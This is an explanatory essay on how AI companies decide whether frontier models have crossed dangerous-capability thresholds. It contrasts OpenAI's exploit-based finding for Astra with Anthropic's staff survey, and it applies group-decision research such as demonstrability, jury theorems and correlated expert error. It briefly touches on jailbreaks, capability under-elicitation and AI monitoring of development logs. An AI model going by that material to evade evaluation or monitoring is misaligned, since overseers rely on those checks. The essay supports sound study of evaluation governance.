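# Can Expert Groups Settle AI Safety Questions by Demonstration, or Only by Consensus?

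## The question and the decisions it concerns

Companies that build the most capable AI models check new ones for dangerous abilities before release. Each company then makes a *determination*, a formal finding of whether the model has reached a *capability threshold*, which is a level of dangerous ability at which the company's own policy calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic (2026), the maker of Claude, announced on 10 February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach a threshold for automating AI research. It based this finding mainly on a survey of 16 employees. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the company's top threshold for cybersecurity. It based this finding on working exploits, which are programs that break into software.

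A group can settle a question by *demonstration* when whoever has the right answer can show the others that it is right. For example, anyone with the skill to run an exploit can see whether it opens the target. A survey can produce at most *consensus*, which is agreement among the members of a group, whether or not they are right. The sixteen Anthropic employees surveyed about Opus 4.6 may well have been right, but none of them could have demonstrated it to a doubtful colleague.

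### Cards and damages

Psychologists who study groups call one of the two sorts of problem an *intellective task*, meaning that it has an answer members can show to be correct within a system they share, such as arithmetic or the rules of a game. For example, a dealer might have a secret rule that red and black cards must alternate. The players put down cards one at a time, the dealer accepts or rejects each, and the players try to work out the rule together. A player who has found the rule can show that it accounts for every card on the table. A player who believes the rule is "hearts only" has to give up that idea as soon as the dealer accepts a spade. Even in this small game, it is easier to show that a rule is wrong than that it is right, because a single card can disprove a wrong rule, while a rival that no card has tested yet may fit the cards as well as the right rule does.

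A *judgmental task* calls for an evaluation or prediction that nobody can show to be correct when the group must decide. Suppose a jury has found a hospital liable for a patient's lost leg and must now set the damages. One juror wants $400,000 and another wants $2 million. They can argue from lost wages, pain and earlier awards, and they can agree on a figure, but no juror can prove it correct the way the card player can prove the rule.

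Many questions fall between those a group can settle by demonstration and those it can settle only by consensus. *Demonstrability* is the degree to which a member who has the right answer can show the others that it is right. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin set out the conditions for it, which concern the people in the group as well as the problem. Demonstrability can also change with time. A forecast is a judgmental task when someone makes it, and it may be possible to check it against the outcome a year later, but that is little help to a company that has to decide this week.

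### How OpenAI makes a determination

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas in which the company thinks AI could cause severe harm: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Each area has a High threshold and, above it, a Critical one.

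Astra's threshold was the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model with suitable tools reaches it if, with no human help, it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw unknown to the software's makers. A model can also qualify by planning and carrying out a novel attack on a well-defended target, given only a high-level goal.

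Testing starts with automated evaluations. For each one, OpenAI sets in advance a score that indicates the model may have reached the threshold. Slower "deep dives" can follow, such as attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or assessments by outside bodies. The results of the automated evaluations go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from several parts of the company. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a deep dive.

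OpenAI writes that a determination reflects not only the scores but also "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which includes how far the tests can be trusted. If a model stays below the preset scores, the group may conclude that it lacks the capability, but does not have to. So even where a threshold reads like a specification for an intellective task, the group must still use its judgement to make the determination.

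The group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. The same person appoints the group's members and its chair, and the chair makes any final decision the group itself needs. No step in this procedure requires the members to agree with each other. The board of directors can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports.

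A High finding requires OpenAI to have adequate safeguards in place before it deploys the model. A Critical finding also requires it to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. When OpenAI wrote these rules in April 2025, it had no Critical model and expected to revise the text before it had one. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a companion document for its legal duties in California and the European Union, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Two weeks before the Astra determination, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework itself.

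OpenAI arrived at the Astra determination in two steps. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI concluded from its evaluations and from expert assessments that it could not rule out critical capabilities. A *rule-out* is a determination that a model has not reached a threshold. A company can fail to reach that determination simply because it is in doubt, for example when its tests were too easy or too few. To announce on 1 September that Astra had met the threshold, OpenAI needed positive evidence that it did.

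### How Anthropic makes one

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026) has four thresholds. Two concern help with chemical and biological weapons, one for people with basic technical training who want known weapons and the other for well-funded teams that want novel ones. A third concerns AI systems with enough access and autonomy to commit serious sabotage. The fourth concerns automated research, and a company's models meet it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. They also meet it if Anthropic can "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities", automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

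Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' gains in one, and those gains multiply. In Anthropic's example, the computing power behind models grows threefold in a baseline year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a doubled rate means an 81-fold gain in one year, not an 18-fold one. Anthropic adds that doubling its researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

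Nobody can observe how fast the field would have moved in the same year without help from AI, so any attempt to show that the threshold has been met relies on an estimated baseline. The word "expect" also allows Anthropic to meet the threshold on a forecast, as it did in a securities filing of 10 November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which the company based its finding on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". One day earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, and that this assessment was uncertain. The two findings are compatible only because the one in the filing is a prediction.

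Preset tests play a smaller role in this policy than in OpenAI's. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in great detail in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, and it instead structures its recommendations around "strong" arguments for safety. Every three to six months, its own specialists draft a Risk Report covering the evidence on the models, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk, and colleagues look for weak points in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then make the final decision on the risk assessment and any plans that follow from it. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, afterwards. Both bodies must explicitly approve the decision when it relies heavily on *marginal risk*, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively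 little to the risk that other developers' models already pose.

In February 2026, Anthropic changed what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Until then, Semafor reports in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company was to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be sure of safety. It now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry. As an example of what Anthropic will do regardless, GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, cites the protections promised at its weapons thresholds, which are access controls, security measures, and classifiers that screen for dangerous use. At the threshold for automated research, Anthropic plans, among other things, to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for signs of trouble. It recommends much more for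 the industry, including security that could stop the strongest state-backed thieves, but does not promise to follow those recommendations if others don't.

Anthropic announced the Opus 4.6 finding two weeks before the February rewrite of the policy, and judged the model against an older threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. Even so, Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out that the model had reached this threshold had become increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

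### Three questions inside one release

A determination is only part of a *release decision*, the choice to deploy a model, restrict it, or hold it back. Someone making that choice has to know what the model can do, judge whether the safeguards are sufficient, and decide how much of the remaining risk is acceptable.

OpenAI's paperwork keeps the first two apart. After the Capabilities Report, staff write a Safeguards Report, in which they list the ways the model could lead to severe harm, match each to particular safeguards, give evidence that these work, and estimate the remaining risk. The evidence can be concrete, such as how often hired attackers with given resources get past the model's refusals, or how long the company takes to patch a newly discovered jailbreak (a way of tricking a model into giving help that it should refuse). But the Safety Advisory Group then has to decide whether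 the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the framework attaches no number to the phrase. That decision depends on how much risk is acceptable, which even skilled attackers can't measure.

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee decides whether to accept residual risk. In the companion *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company puts "systemic risk acceptance determination" under a separate heading from the risk analysis. Anthropic requires each Risk Report to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks identified.

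Separating the questions is useful because people can agree on one and disagree on the next. Two engineers might watch Astra break into the same server and agree on its capability. One of them doubts that the company's monitoring would catch a patient attacker. The other trusts the monitoring but thinks a better coding tool doesn't justify even a very small chance of a blackout across a continent. Rerunning the exploit wouldn't help either of them persuade the other.

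OpenAI also reserves the right to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, that OpenAI says so publicly, and that it stays more protective than the rival. The rival's release changes the circumstances in which OpenAI decides how much additional risk to accept, but it is not evidence of what OpenAI's model can do or how well its classifiers work.

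### Two meanings of "elicitation"

The word *elicitation* has a different meaning on each side of this subject. *Capability elicitation* is the use of prompting, tools and training to bring out the most a model can do. For its threshold tests, OpenAI uses the strongest settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses, and the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps). OpenAI treats each result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because someone may later find a better method. Testers can also fail to use methods that already exist. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, where the tester has the model reason step by step, though it believed the risk of a substantial underestimate was low.

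*Expert elicitation* is a structured procedure for obtaining experts' probabilities or estimates and combining them. OpenAI allows its Safety Advisory Group to seek independent expert opinions and treats them as one part of the evidence, but its Preparedness Framework contains no method for combining them when they conflict. When a company's model passes every test it has, the tests stop being informative, and the company can either build harder ones or ask its staff what they think, which is much quicker.

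### When one dissenter should win

Suppose fifteen of sixteen evaluators believe a model cannot break into a certain system, but the sixteenth has a log of the model doing it, and the others can rerun the attack. The group should adopt the sixteenth evaluator's answer as soon as it has checked the log, regardless of how many members disagreed at first. Psychologists call this pattern *truth wins*.

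If the question is instead whether the model's successors will double the pace of AI research within a year, the dissenter and the other fifteen all have forecasts with reasons behind them. A count of their views may be evidence here. How strong it is depends on whether the fifteen formed their views separately, whether their past forecasts were any good, and whether they have all read the same few test results and talk to each other regularly, none of which an outsider can learn from the count. If the question is how much risk of catastrophe the model's benefits are worth, an outsider can mostly learn from a count what these sixteen people prefer.

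A group that treats the break-in as a matter of opinion will let a majority vote override a proof. It is also a mistake to treat the forecast as something that can be proved, because the group may then let its most confident member decide, or dismiss every worry until somebody can demonstrate the harm, which for some harms is far too late.

Real dissent is often harder to classify because part of the evidence is secret. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, examined Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report with access to unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*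 (2026) explains why outsiders cannot check such a judgement. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, and much of the redacted material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. METR could argue its case to people at Anthropic who had seen the same data and were also unsure how to interpret it, but it could offer everyone else little more than its judgement.

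## Models of how groups reach an answer

In 1986, Laughlin and Alan Ellis published four conditions for demonstrability in a study of how groups solve mathematical problems. The members must share a system for working out the answer, such as arithmetic or the vocabulary of a language. They need enough information to get the answer from that system. The members who are wrong must understand the system well enough to recognise the right answer. And the member who is right must have the ability, motivation and time to show it to them.

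Suppose ten people at a party each shake hands once with everyone else, and five of them try to work out how many handshakes there were. Four say 90, because each of the ten people shook nine hands. The fifth says 45, because that method counts every handshake twice. She can show this by having three people shake hands, which takes three handshakes, not the six that the other method gives. This wouldn't settle the question if nobody knew how many people had come, or if the other four couldn't follow her argument. It also wouldn't if she was too shy to speak, had to leave before she could explain, or had bet on the others getting it wrong.

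In *Group Cognition*, Levine and Smith give the example of brewers who work for themselves and so have little reason to tell each other about an outstanding recipe. Competing AI companies have similar reasons to keep evidence to themselves. Levine and Smith add that few tasks fully meet all four conditions for demonstrating an answer.

Laughlin and Ellis also proposed that the more demonstrable an answer is, the fewer members need to favour it for the group to choose it. Hopthrow and Hulbert (2005) expect one correct member to be enough for a question like "What is 5 + 4?", in *The Effect of Group Decision Making on Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*. If the answer is harder to demonstrate, it may take two. For a question with no demonstrable answer, such as whether nature or nurture matters more, they expect the group to choose whatever most or all of its members already favour.

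A correct answer may need two supporters before a group accepts it, a pattern psychologists call *truth-supported wins*. For example, if one member thinks "lugubrious" means mournful and nobody has a dictionary, the others may not believe her. If a second member remembers the same meaning, they probably will, because two people are unlikely to have invented the same definition.

### From individual answers to a group answer

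In 1973 the psychologist James Davis published a method for turning ideas like these into predictions. His *social decision scheme* is a table. Each row is a way the members might be split before they talk, and its entries are the probabilities that a group with that split will choose each answer. A researcher can test people alone to find out how often they are right, calculate how often each split should occur in a group, and use the table to predict how often groups will be right. If real groups do much better or worse than predicted, they are probably combining their answers in some other way.

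If five people each have a 0.3 probability of getting a problem right before they meet, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.7⁵, or 0.168. The chance that exactly one is right is 5 × 0.3 × 0.7⁴, or 0.360, because any of the five could be the one who is right. The other rows work the same way.

| Members right at the start | Probability | Truth wins | Truth-supported wins | Majority wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
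| 0 | 0.168 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 1 | 0.360 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 2 | 0.309 | right | right | wrong |
| 3 | 0.132 | right | right | right |
| 4 | 0.028 | right | right | right |
| 5 | 0.002 | right | right | right |

Under truth wins, the group fails only if all five members start out wrong, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83. Under truth-supported wins, it also fails when only one member starts out right, so its probability of success falls to 1 − 0.168 − 0.360 = 0.47. Under majority rule, at least three members have to start out right, which has probability 0.132 + 0.028 + 0.002, or about 0.16. With the same individual knowledge, these five people could be right 83% or 16% of the time, depending on whether those who know the answer can convince those who don't.

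Making the group larger widens the gap between the two schemes. Fifteen people of the same ability would succeed 99.5% of the time under truth wins but only 5% of the time under majority rule, much less often than one of them picked at random. *The more the merrier?*, a study of group size, reports that larger groups can do worse on some problems of low demonstrability. The choice of scheme matters much less when the members are good at the task. Five people who are each right with probability 0.8 succeed more than 99.9% of the time under truth wins and 94% of the time under majority rule.

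On judgmental tasks, the larger faction usually wins. Levine and Smith give four possible reasons. A larger faction has more arguments and more time to make them. It has more power to reward or punish other members. People in a minority feel insecure about their opinions. And members who want the group to agree favor the side closest to consensus. Only the number of arguments has much to do with which side is right, and even that is doubtful, since a large faction can make many bad arguments.

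A single task can involve both kinds of scheme. In the card game described earlier, players can demonstrate that a rule is wrong, but nobody can prove which of the surviving rules the group should test next. According to Levine and Smith, groups often choose the one with the most supporters. A player who has the right rule may therefore have to wait a few rounds, but she is very likely to prevail if the group gets enough rounds, because no card will ever count against her rule.

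### Condorcet's jury theorem

A majority can also be a good guide to the truth when nobody can prove which answer is correct, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785. Suppose a group must choose between two alternatives, one of which is correct. If the members choose independently and each has the same probability, above one half, of choosing correctly, then the majority is more likely to be right than any single member. The probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows.

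List, in *Collective Wisdom*, explains the theorem with a biased coin. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, ten tosses might easily produce more tails than heads, but a thousand tosses almost certainly won't. Similarly, if each voter is right with probability 0.6, the majority in a group of 15 is right with probability 0.79, and in a group of 101 with probability 0.98. More accurate voters can reach the same reliability in a smaller group. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, calculate that if each voter is right with probability 0.8, the majority in a group of 13 is right with probability above 0.99.

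When each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, as on a question that misleads most people, a group is less likely to be right than a single person, and gets worse as it grows. If each voter is right with probability 0.4, the group's probability of being right approaches zero as more voters are added.

Grofman and colleagues report that even when voters differ in competence, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows, as long as average competence stays above one half. But in small groups, unequal competence can produce odd results. In their example, two members are each right with probability 0.8 and the third is always wrong. A two-to-one majority in this group is right two times out of three, but a unanimous vote is always wrong because it includes the third member. A larger majority is reliably better evidence only if every member is more likely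 to be right than wrong.

Grofman and colleagues also survey results in which majority verdicts in jury trials are better than unanimous ones at both convicting the guilty and acquitting the innocent. A key assumption is that a minority that is right is no more likely to persuade the majority than an equally large minority that is wrong. This assumption fails when the minority can demonstrate its answer. The woman who counted 45 handshakes was outnumbered four to one, but she was much more likely to persuade the others than if she had been the only one to say 90. The jury theorem is therefore useful mainly for questions that have a right answer nobody in the room can prove.

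Jury theorems require that there be a right answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* applies them to any collective decision that can be correct or incorrect, which includes actions and attitudes as well as beliefs, but adds that it is controversial whether attitudes other than beliefs can be correct. If there is no correct amount of risk to accept, for example, a vote on it cannot be accurate, though it may still be fair.

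### Sixteen experts who count as two

Experts in a small field often violate the assumption of independence because they read the same papers and learn from the same teachers. The simplest violation is copying. One model by Grofman and colleagues has an opinion leader, whom each voter follows with some probability and otherwise ignores. If that probability is 1, the group is exactly as accurate as its leader, whatever its size.

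People can also share an error without copying anyone. Imagine a large panel whose members all judge an AI model from the report of a single test. There is an 80% chance that the testers ran the test well. If they did, each panellist has a 0.7 probability of reaching the right conclusion; if they didn't, the probability is only 0.2. Overall, a panellist is right with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6. The majority will almost always be right if the test was good and wrong if it was bad, so the panel can never be right more than about 80% of the time. If the panellists' errors were independent, with the same 0.6 probability of being right, the majority of a thousand would almost always be right.

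This is still better than 60%. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in *Social Epistemology*, conclude more generally that, under assumptions they consider defensible, groups do better than individuals but do not become infallible. Lundberg, in *The Importance of Expertise in Group Decisions*, shows that one person can do better than a group that takes a majority vote and ignores the dependence among its members. In the example, an engineer who noticed whether the testers had run the test properly, and was therefore right 90% of the time, would be a better guide than the thousand people who had only read the report.

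When experts give numerical estimates and not votes, there is a simple formula for how much shared error costs. Suppose each of *n* experts makes errors of the same typical size, and the errors average out to zero in the long run. The variance of an estimate is the average of its squared error. If the errors are independent, taking the mean of the *n* estimates divides the variance by *n*. If each pair of errors has a correlation of *r*, the variance of the mean is larger than that by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. The mean is therefore only as accurate as the mean of

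*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent estimates. With 16 experts and a correlation of 0.5, this effective number is 16 / 8.5, or about 1.9. Recruiting more experts of the same kind is nearly useless, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, which here is 2. If the correlation were only 0.1, the 16 experts would count as 6.4.

Here *r* is the correlation among the experts' errors, not their answers. Sixteen experts who give nearly the same estimate may all be right, or they may have made the same mistake. Finding out which requires comparing their past estimates with what turned out to be true, and for new questions there may be no past estimates. So nobody can calculate *r* from the answers alone in a survey like Anthropic's of 16 employees about Opus 4.6, and 0.5 is only an illustration. But colleagues who use the same model at the same company seem unlikely to have errors with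 a correlation near zero.

The formula also shows how much one outsider can add. Suppose a group has 15 experts whose errors correlate at 0.5, and an equally accurate person joins whose errors are uncorrelated with theirs. With the best weights, which give the newcomer about a third of the total, the effective number rises from 1.9 to 2.9. With equal weights, it rises only to about 2.1.

Shared errors also weaken the protection that a unanimity rule offers. Suppose a committee can declare a model safe only if all ten members agree, and each member is right with probability 0.6. List calculates that, if their judgements are independent, the committee will accept a true proposition only 0.6% of the time and a false one about 0.01% of the time. A cautious company might accept that trade-off. But if all ten members repeat the conclusion of the same test report, which is right 60% of the time,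 they will unanimously approve 40% of the unsafe models.

### Voting on the reasons or on the result

So far the group has had only one question to answer. Ruling out that an AI model has reached a capability threshold requires answering at least two: whether the test drew out the model's full capability, and whether the measured capability is below the threshold. The test supports a rule-out only if both answers are yes.

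Three reviewers, A, B and C, might judge the matter like this:

| | The test drew out the full capability | The measured capability is below the threshold | The test supports a rule-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

None of the three has made a mistake in logic. B thinks some of the model's partial successes should count as passes, which would put the model over the threshold. C agrees with the score but thinks the testers gave up too early. Two of the three accept that the test was thorough, and two accept that the score was low enough, but two reject the rule-out that follows from those statements. List and the philosopher Philip Pettit call this the *discursive dilemma*.

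List and Franz Dietrich have proved that there are limits to how far a better voting rule can solve this problem. They consider procedures that work for any combination of consistent individual opinions, give a verdict on every proposition, and decide each proposition only from the votes on it, using the same rule for each. If the propositions are logically connected in ways like those above, such a procedure can guarantee consistent results only if it always adopts one particular person's opinions or always adopts the opposite of them.

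A group that wants consistency without a dictator must therefore give something up. It could require more than a two-thirds majority for any verdict, but the three reviewers in this example would then reach no verdict on anything. List shows that majority voting is consistent if the members can be lined up so that, for every proposition, all of its supporters are on one side of all of its opponents. Discussion might produce such an order, but a committee can't count on it. OpenAI's framework avoids the problem by giving the chief executive the final decision, which the theorem allows. The decision is then only as reliable as the chief executive, who can still listen to the committee first.

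The other option is to treat some propositions differently from others. The reviewers could vote on the two premises and accept whatever follows, which would approve the rule-out, or vote only on the conclusion, which would reject it. Rabinowicz and Bovens (2004), in *Democracy and Argument*, examine which procedure is better at finding the truth, using the example of a university committee that grants tenure only to candidates who are good at both teaching and research.

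The better voting method for the three reviewers depends on whether it is worse to reject a justified rule-out or to approve an unjustified one. Suppose each reviewer has a 0.65 probability of being right about each premise, independently of the others. If both premises are true, a reviewer judges the rule-out justified only if she is right about both, which has a probability of 0.65² = 0.42. A majority vote on the conclusion then approves the rule-out 38% of the time, while majority votes on each premise approve it 52% of the time. If the score was below the threshold but the testers gave up too early, the rule-out is unjustified. Voting on the premises then approves it 20% of the time, and voting on the conclusion approves it 13% of the time.

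With three reviewers, then, a company that mainly fears clearing a dangerous model should have them vote on the conclusion. But List shows that if a large enough panel with these abilities votes independently on the premises, it will almost certainly get everything right. If it votes on the conclusion instead, it will almost never approve a rule-out, even when it is justified. The company may also be able to have different people judge different premises, with specialists in testing deciding whether the test was thorough and specialists in the dangerous field deciding whether the score was low enough.

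When a group votes on premises, a member can change the result by voting insincerely. B opposes the rule-out but thinks the test was thorough. If B votes that it wasn't, the vote on the test becomes two to one against, and the rule-out fails. Whoever decides which statements count as premises can also influence the result.

List's historical example shows what happens when one of the premises is about values. In 1789, France's Constituent Assembly debated whether parliament should have two chambers. The reactionaries thought two chambers would stabilise the regime, and opposed them because they wanted it to fall. The radicals wanted a stable regime but thought two chambers would have the opposite effect. Only the moderates both wanted stability and believed two chambers would bring it. The Assembly voted on the conclusion, and the proposal lost, although a majority accepted each premise.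 The two engineers who disagreed about Astra could likewise both vote against releasing it, and nobody could tell from the count that their reasons differed.

### When agreement is evidence

Outsiders often cannot examine the arguments and can see only that the experts agree. The philosopher Boaz Miller (2013), in *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?*, argues that whether they should take this agreement as a sign of knowledge depends on the best explanation for it. Researchers might agree because they know the truth, but also because they share a bias or are fighting a common enemy.

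Miller gives three conditions under which knowledge is the best explanation of a group's agreement. The first is *social calibration*, meaning that the researchers use their terms in the same way and share standards of evidence and background assumptions, so that they are not just agreeing on a form of words. The second is *apparent consilience of evidence*, meaning that several different lines of evidence seem to support the conclusion. The third is *social diversity*. The people who agree should differ in things like sex, nationality, politics and whether they work in industry or at a university, because they are then less likely to all share a bias.

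These conditions fit well with the mathematics. Calibration resembles the shared system that Laughlin and Ellis require for a demonstration. Several lines of evidence protect a panel from being misled by one bad test, and a diverse group's errors are likely to be less correlated. But diversity helps only if members differ in ways that affect their mistakes. Sixteen people from sixteen countries can all be misled by the same test report. Outsiders can usually find out where experts come from more easily than what they have read.

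Miriam Solomon, a philosopher of medicine, is much more sceptical of organised agreement. Her best-known criticism is of the consensus conferences that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ran from 1977 until 2013. For each conference, the NIH chose a panel of people with relevant training but no strong stake in the controversy. The panel heard evidence from experts, wrote a statement, and presented it in public, all within about three days.

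In *The Social Epistemology of NIH Consensus Conferences* (2007), Solomon argues that the NIH usually held these conferences after researchers had already agreed, so they did not usually settle scientific controversies. The NIH meant to hold each one earlier, when there was enough evidence to decide the question but researchers had not yet agreed on the answer. For example, it convened a panel on stomach ulcers in 1994, after trials had shown that antibiotics against the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* could stop most ulcers from coming back. A conference like that can spread the findings to doctors and give them authority, but it adds little to what researchers know.

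Solomon also objects that in any group that talks until it agrees, members may keep quiet about their doubts or defer to whoever is most confident or most senior. In *Groupthink Versus the Wisdom of Crowds* (2006), she argues that it can be better to combine people's separate judgements without any discussion. The jury theorem supports her on questions where nobody can demonstrate the answer, since discussion tends to make people's errors more alike. But her remedy would work badly on a demonstrable question. The five people at the party, for example, would have reached the wrong answer, 90, if they had voted by secret ballot.

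Laszlo Kosolosky and Jeroen Van Bouwel (2014) defend the conferences in *Explicating Ways of Consensus-Making in Science and Society*. They distinguish agreement among researchers from agreement between researchers and the wider society, and place the conferences in the second category. A panel that has to defend its statement to outsiders, who can contest it, must examine the evidence carefully even if the specialists already agree among themselves. This seems right, but it makes the value of a conference depend on whether anybody actually gets to contest the statement, and three days leave little time for that.

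In *Should We Aim for Consensus?*, John Beatty and Alfred Moore (2010) defend a kind of agreement that does not require everyone to have the same opinion. They think a group's conclusion deserves trust because of the quality of the deliberation behind it, and that deliberation is better when there is a minority the others cannot dismiss. If a group has to be unanimous to be believed, its members are tempted to hide their disagreements. Beatty and Moore propose that the minority accept the majority's view as the group's position, while the group openly reports who disagreed. If a safety panel voted twelve to four that a model's safeguards were sufficient and published the reasons on both sides, an outsider could see whether the four doubted the evidence or were just less willing to accept risk.

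## Laboratory experiments on group problem solving

*Group size, member ability, and social decision schemes on an intellective task* (Laughlin, Kerr and colleagues, 1975) compared decision schemes using 510 college students and a difficult vocabulary test. The students took the test alone, then retook it either alone or in groups of two to five. Of the nine schemes specified in advance, truth-supported wins fitted the results best, especially in larger groups and groups of abler students.

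A scheme based on an earlier study of 240 four-person groups fitted even better. In this scheme, the only member who knows a word is under strong pressure to conform, and a group in which nobody knew the word at first does somewhat better than its members did alone.

Studies of different tasks had usually used different people, so it was hard to tell whether the task or the people determined the scheme. *Social decision schemes of the same four-person groups* (Laughlin, Kerr and colleagues, 1976) therefore gave 501 high school girls two tests, first alone and then either alone again or in groups of four. One was the Remote Associates Test, which asks for a word that goes with three others. For "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake", the answer is "cheese", which anyone can check immediately on hearing it. As predicted, the "truth wins" scheme fitted this test best. On the other test, which measured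 general mental ability, a lone member with the right answer again faced strong pressure to conform. The same group could therefore accept a lone member's answer on one test and resist it on the other.

Mathematical problems resemble the word puzzles in this respect. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier) cites Laughlin and Ellis's 1986 study as one of many in which discussion improved performance on such problems, and says that "truth wins" describes the results best.

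Working out a rule from examples, as in the card game, falls in between. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared groups of four with four people working separately. The groups were as good as the best of the four individuals at rejecting implausible rules, but only as good as the second-best at finding the correct one. A group should match its best individual if one correct member is always enough, and its second-best if it always takes two. So these groups behaved as if one member could eliminate a bad rule, but a good rule needed a second supporter. With more information, the groups and the two best individuals improved, but the two weakest did not.

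### Four cards

The *Wason selection task* is a puzzle about how to test a rule. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and they show E, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether the rule is true?

In the Wason selection task, people choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many people choose E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could. Trouche and colleagues report that David Moshman and Molly Geil found in 1998 that 70% to 80% of participants solved the puzzle when they discussed it in small groups, compared with 10% to 20% when they worked alone. Later experiments found smaller gaps, such as 50% in groups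 against 9% alone, and 63% against 20%. A member who understands why the 7 matters can ask the others what they would say if it had an E on the back, so they don't have to take her word for the answer.

Groups don't have this advantage on every problem in logic. Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, in *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, had 239 Argentinian undergraduates evaluate syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises and a conclusion, either alone or in groups. The groups did better overall, but not significantly better on the invalid syllogisms. A single counterexample is enough to show that an argument is invalid, but somebody in the group has to think of it first.

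### Arguments or confidence

People who know the answer are often more confident than people who don't, so groups might choose the right answer only because the people who favor it are more confident. In 1997, Paul Zarnoth and Janet Sniezek had pairs of people solve easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident member was right adopted that member's answer, but so did 7 of the 12 pairs whose more confident member was wrong. In 2013, Nicholas Aramovich and James Larson also found that confidence mattered more than correctness during discussion, partly because people who were the only ones with the right answer did not speak up if they were unsure of themselves.

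Trouche and colleagues point out that in experiments with multiple-choice tests, some people get the right answer by guessing. These people are likely to have low confidence and can't explain their answer, so if they fail to persuade the others, we learn little about whether good arguments work. To avoid this problem, Trouche and colleagues either used open questions or counted an answer as correct only if the person gave a sound reason for it.

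Their first experiment removed all signs of confidence. They gave 42 students in Paris three problems. One was to find the price of a ball, given that a bat and the ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. (The answer is 5 cents, but 10 cents is tempting.) After each problem, the student read a printed argument by an earlier participant. In 40 cases, a student who was wrong read an argument for the right answer, and in 18 of those the student switched to it. In 35 cases, a student who was right read an argument for the wrong answer, and none switched.

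The next experiment used a different puzzle. Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. We aren't told whether Linda is married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people answer that there is no way to tell.

Of 166 online participants who gave the usual wrong answer, 39% changed their minds after reading one argument for the right one. None of the 19 who had been right changed theirs. People who were very sure of the wrong answer were no less likely to switch than those who had doubts. The researchers also changed the question so that the same argument no longer worked. Only one of 26 people then accepted the argument, which suggests that its logic rather than its wording had persuaded people before.

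These experiments involved no conversation, so the researchers next gave the puzzle to 98 students in Switzerland, first alone and then in groups of three to five that had to agree on an answer. They analysed 22 groups. The share of students with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. Eleven groups had at least one member who was right at the start, and all eleven adopted the right answer. In five of them, a single member persuaded all the others, who had started with the same wrong answer. In four of the eleven, the most confident member had started with a wrong answer.

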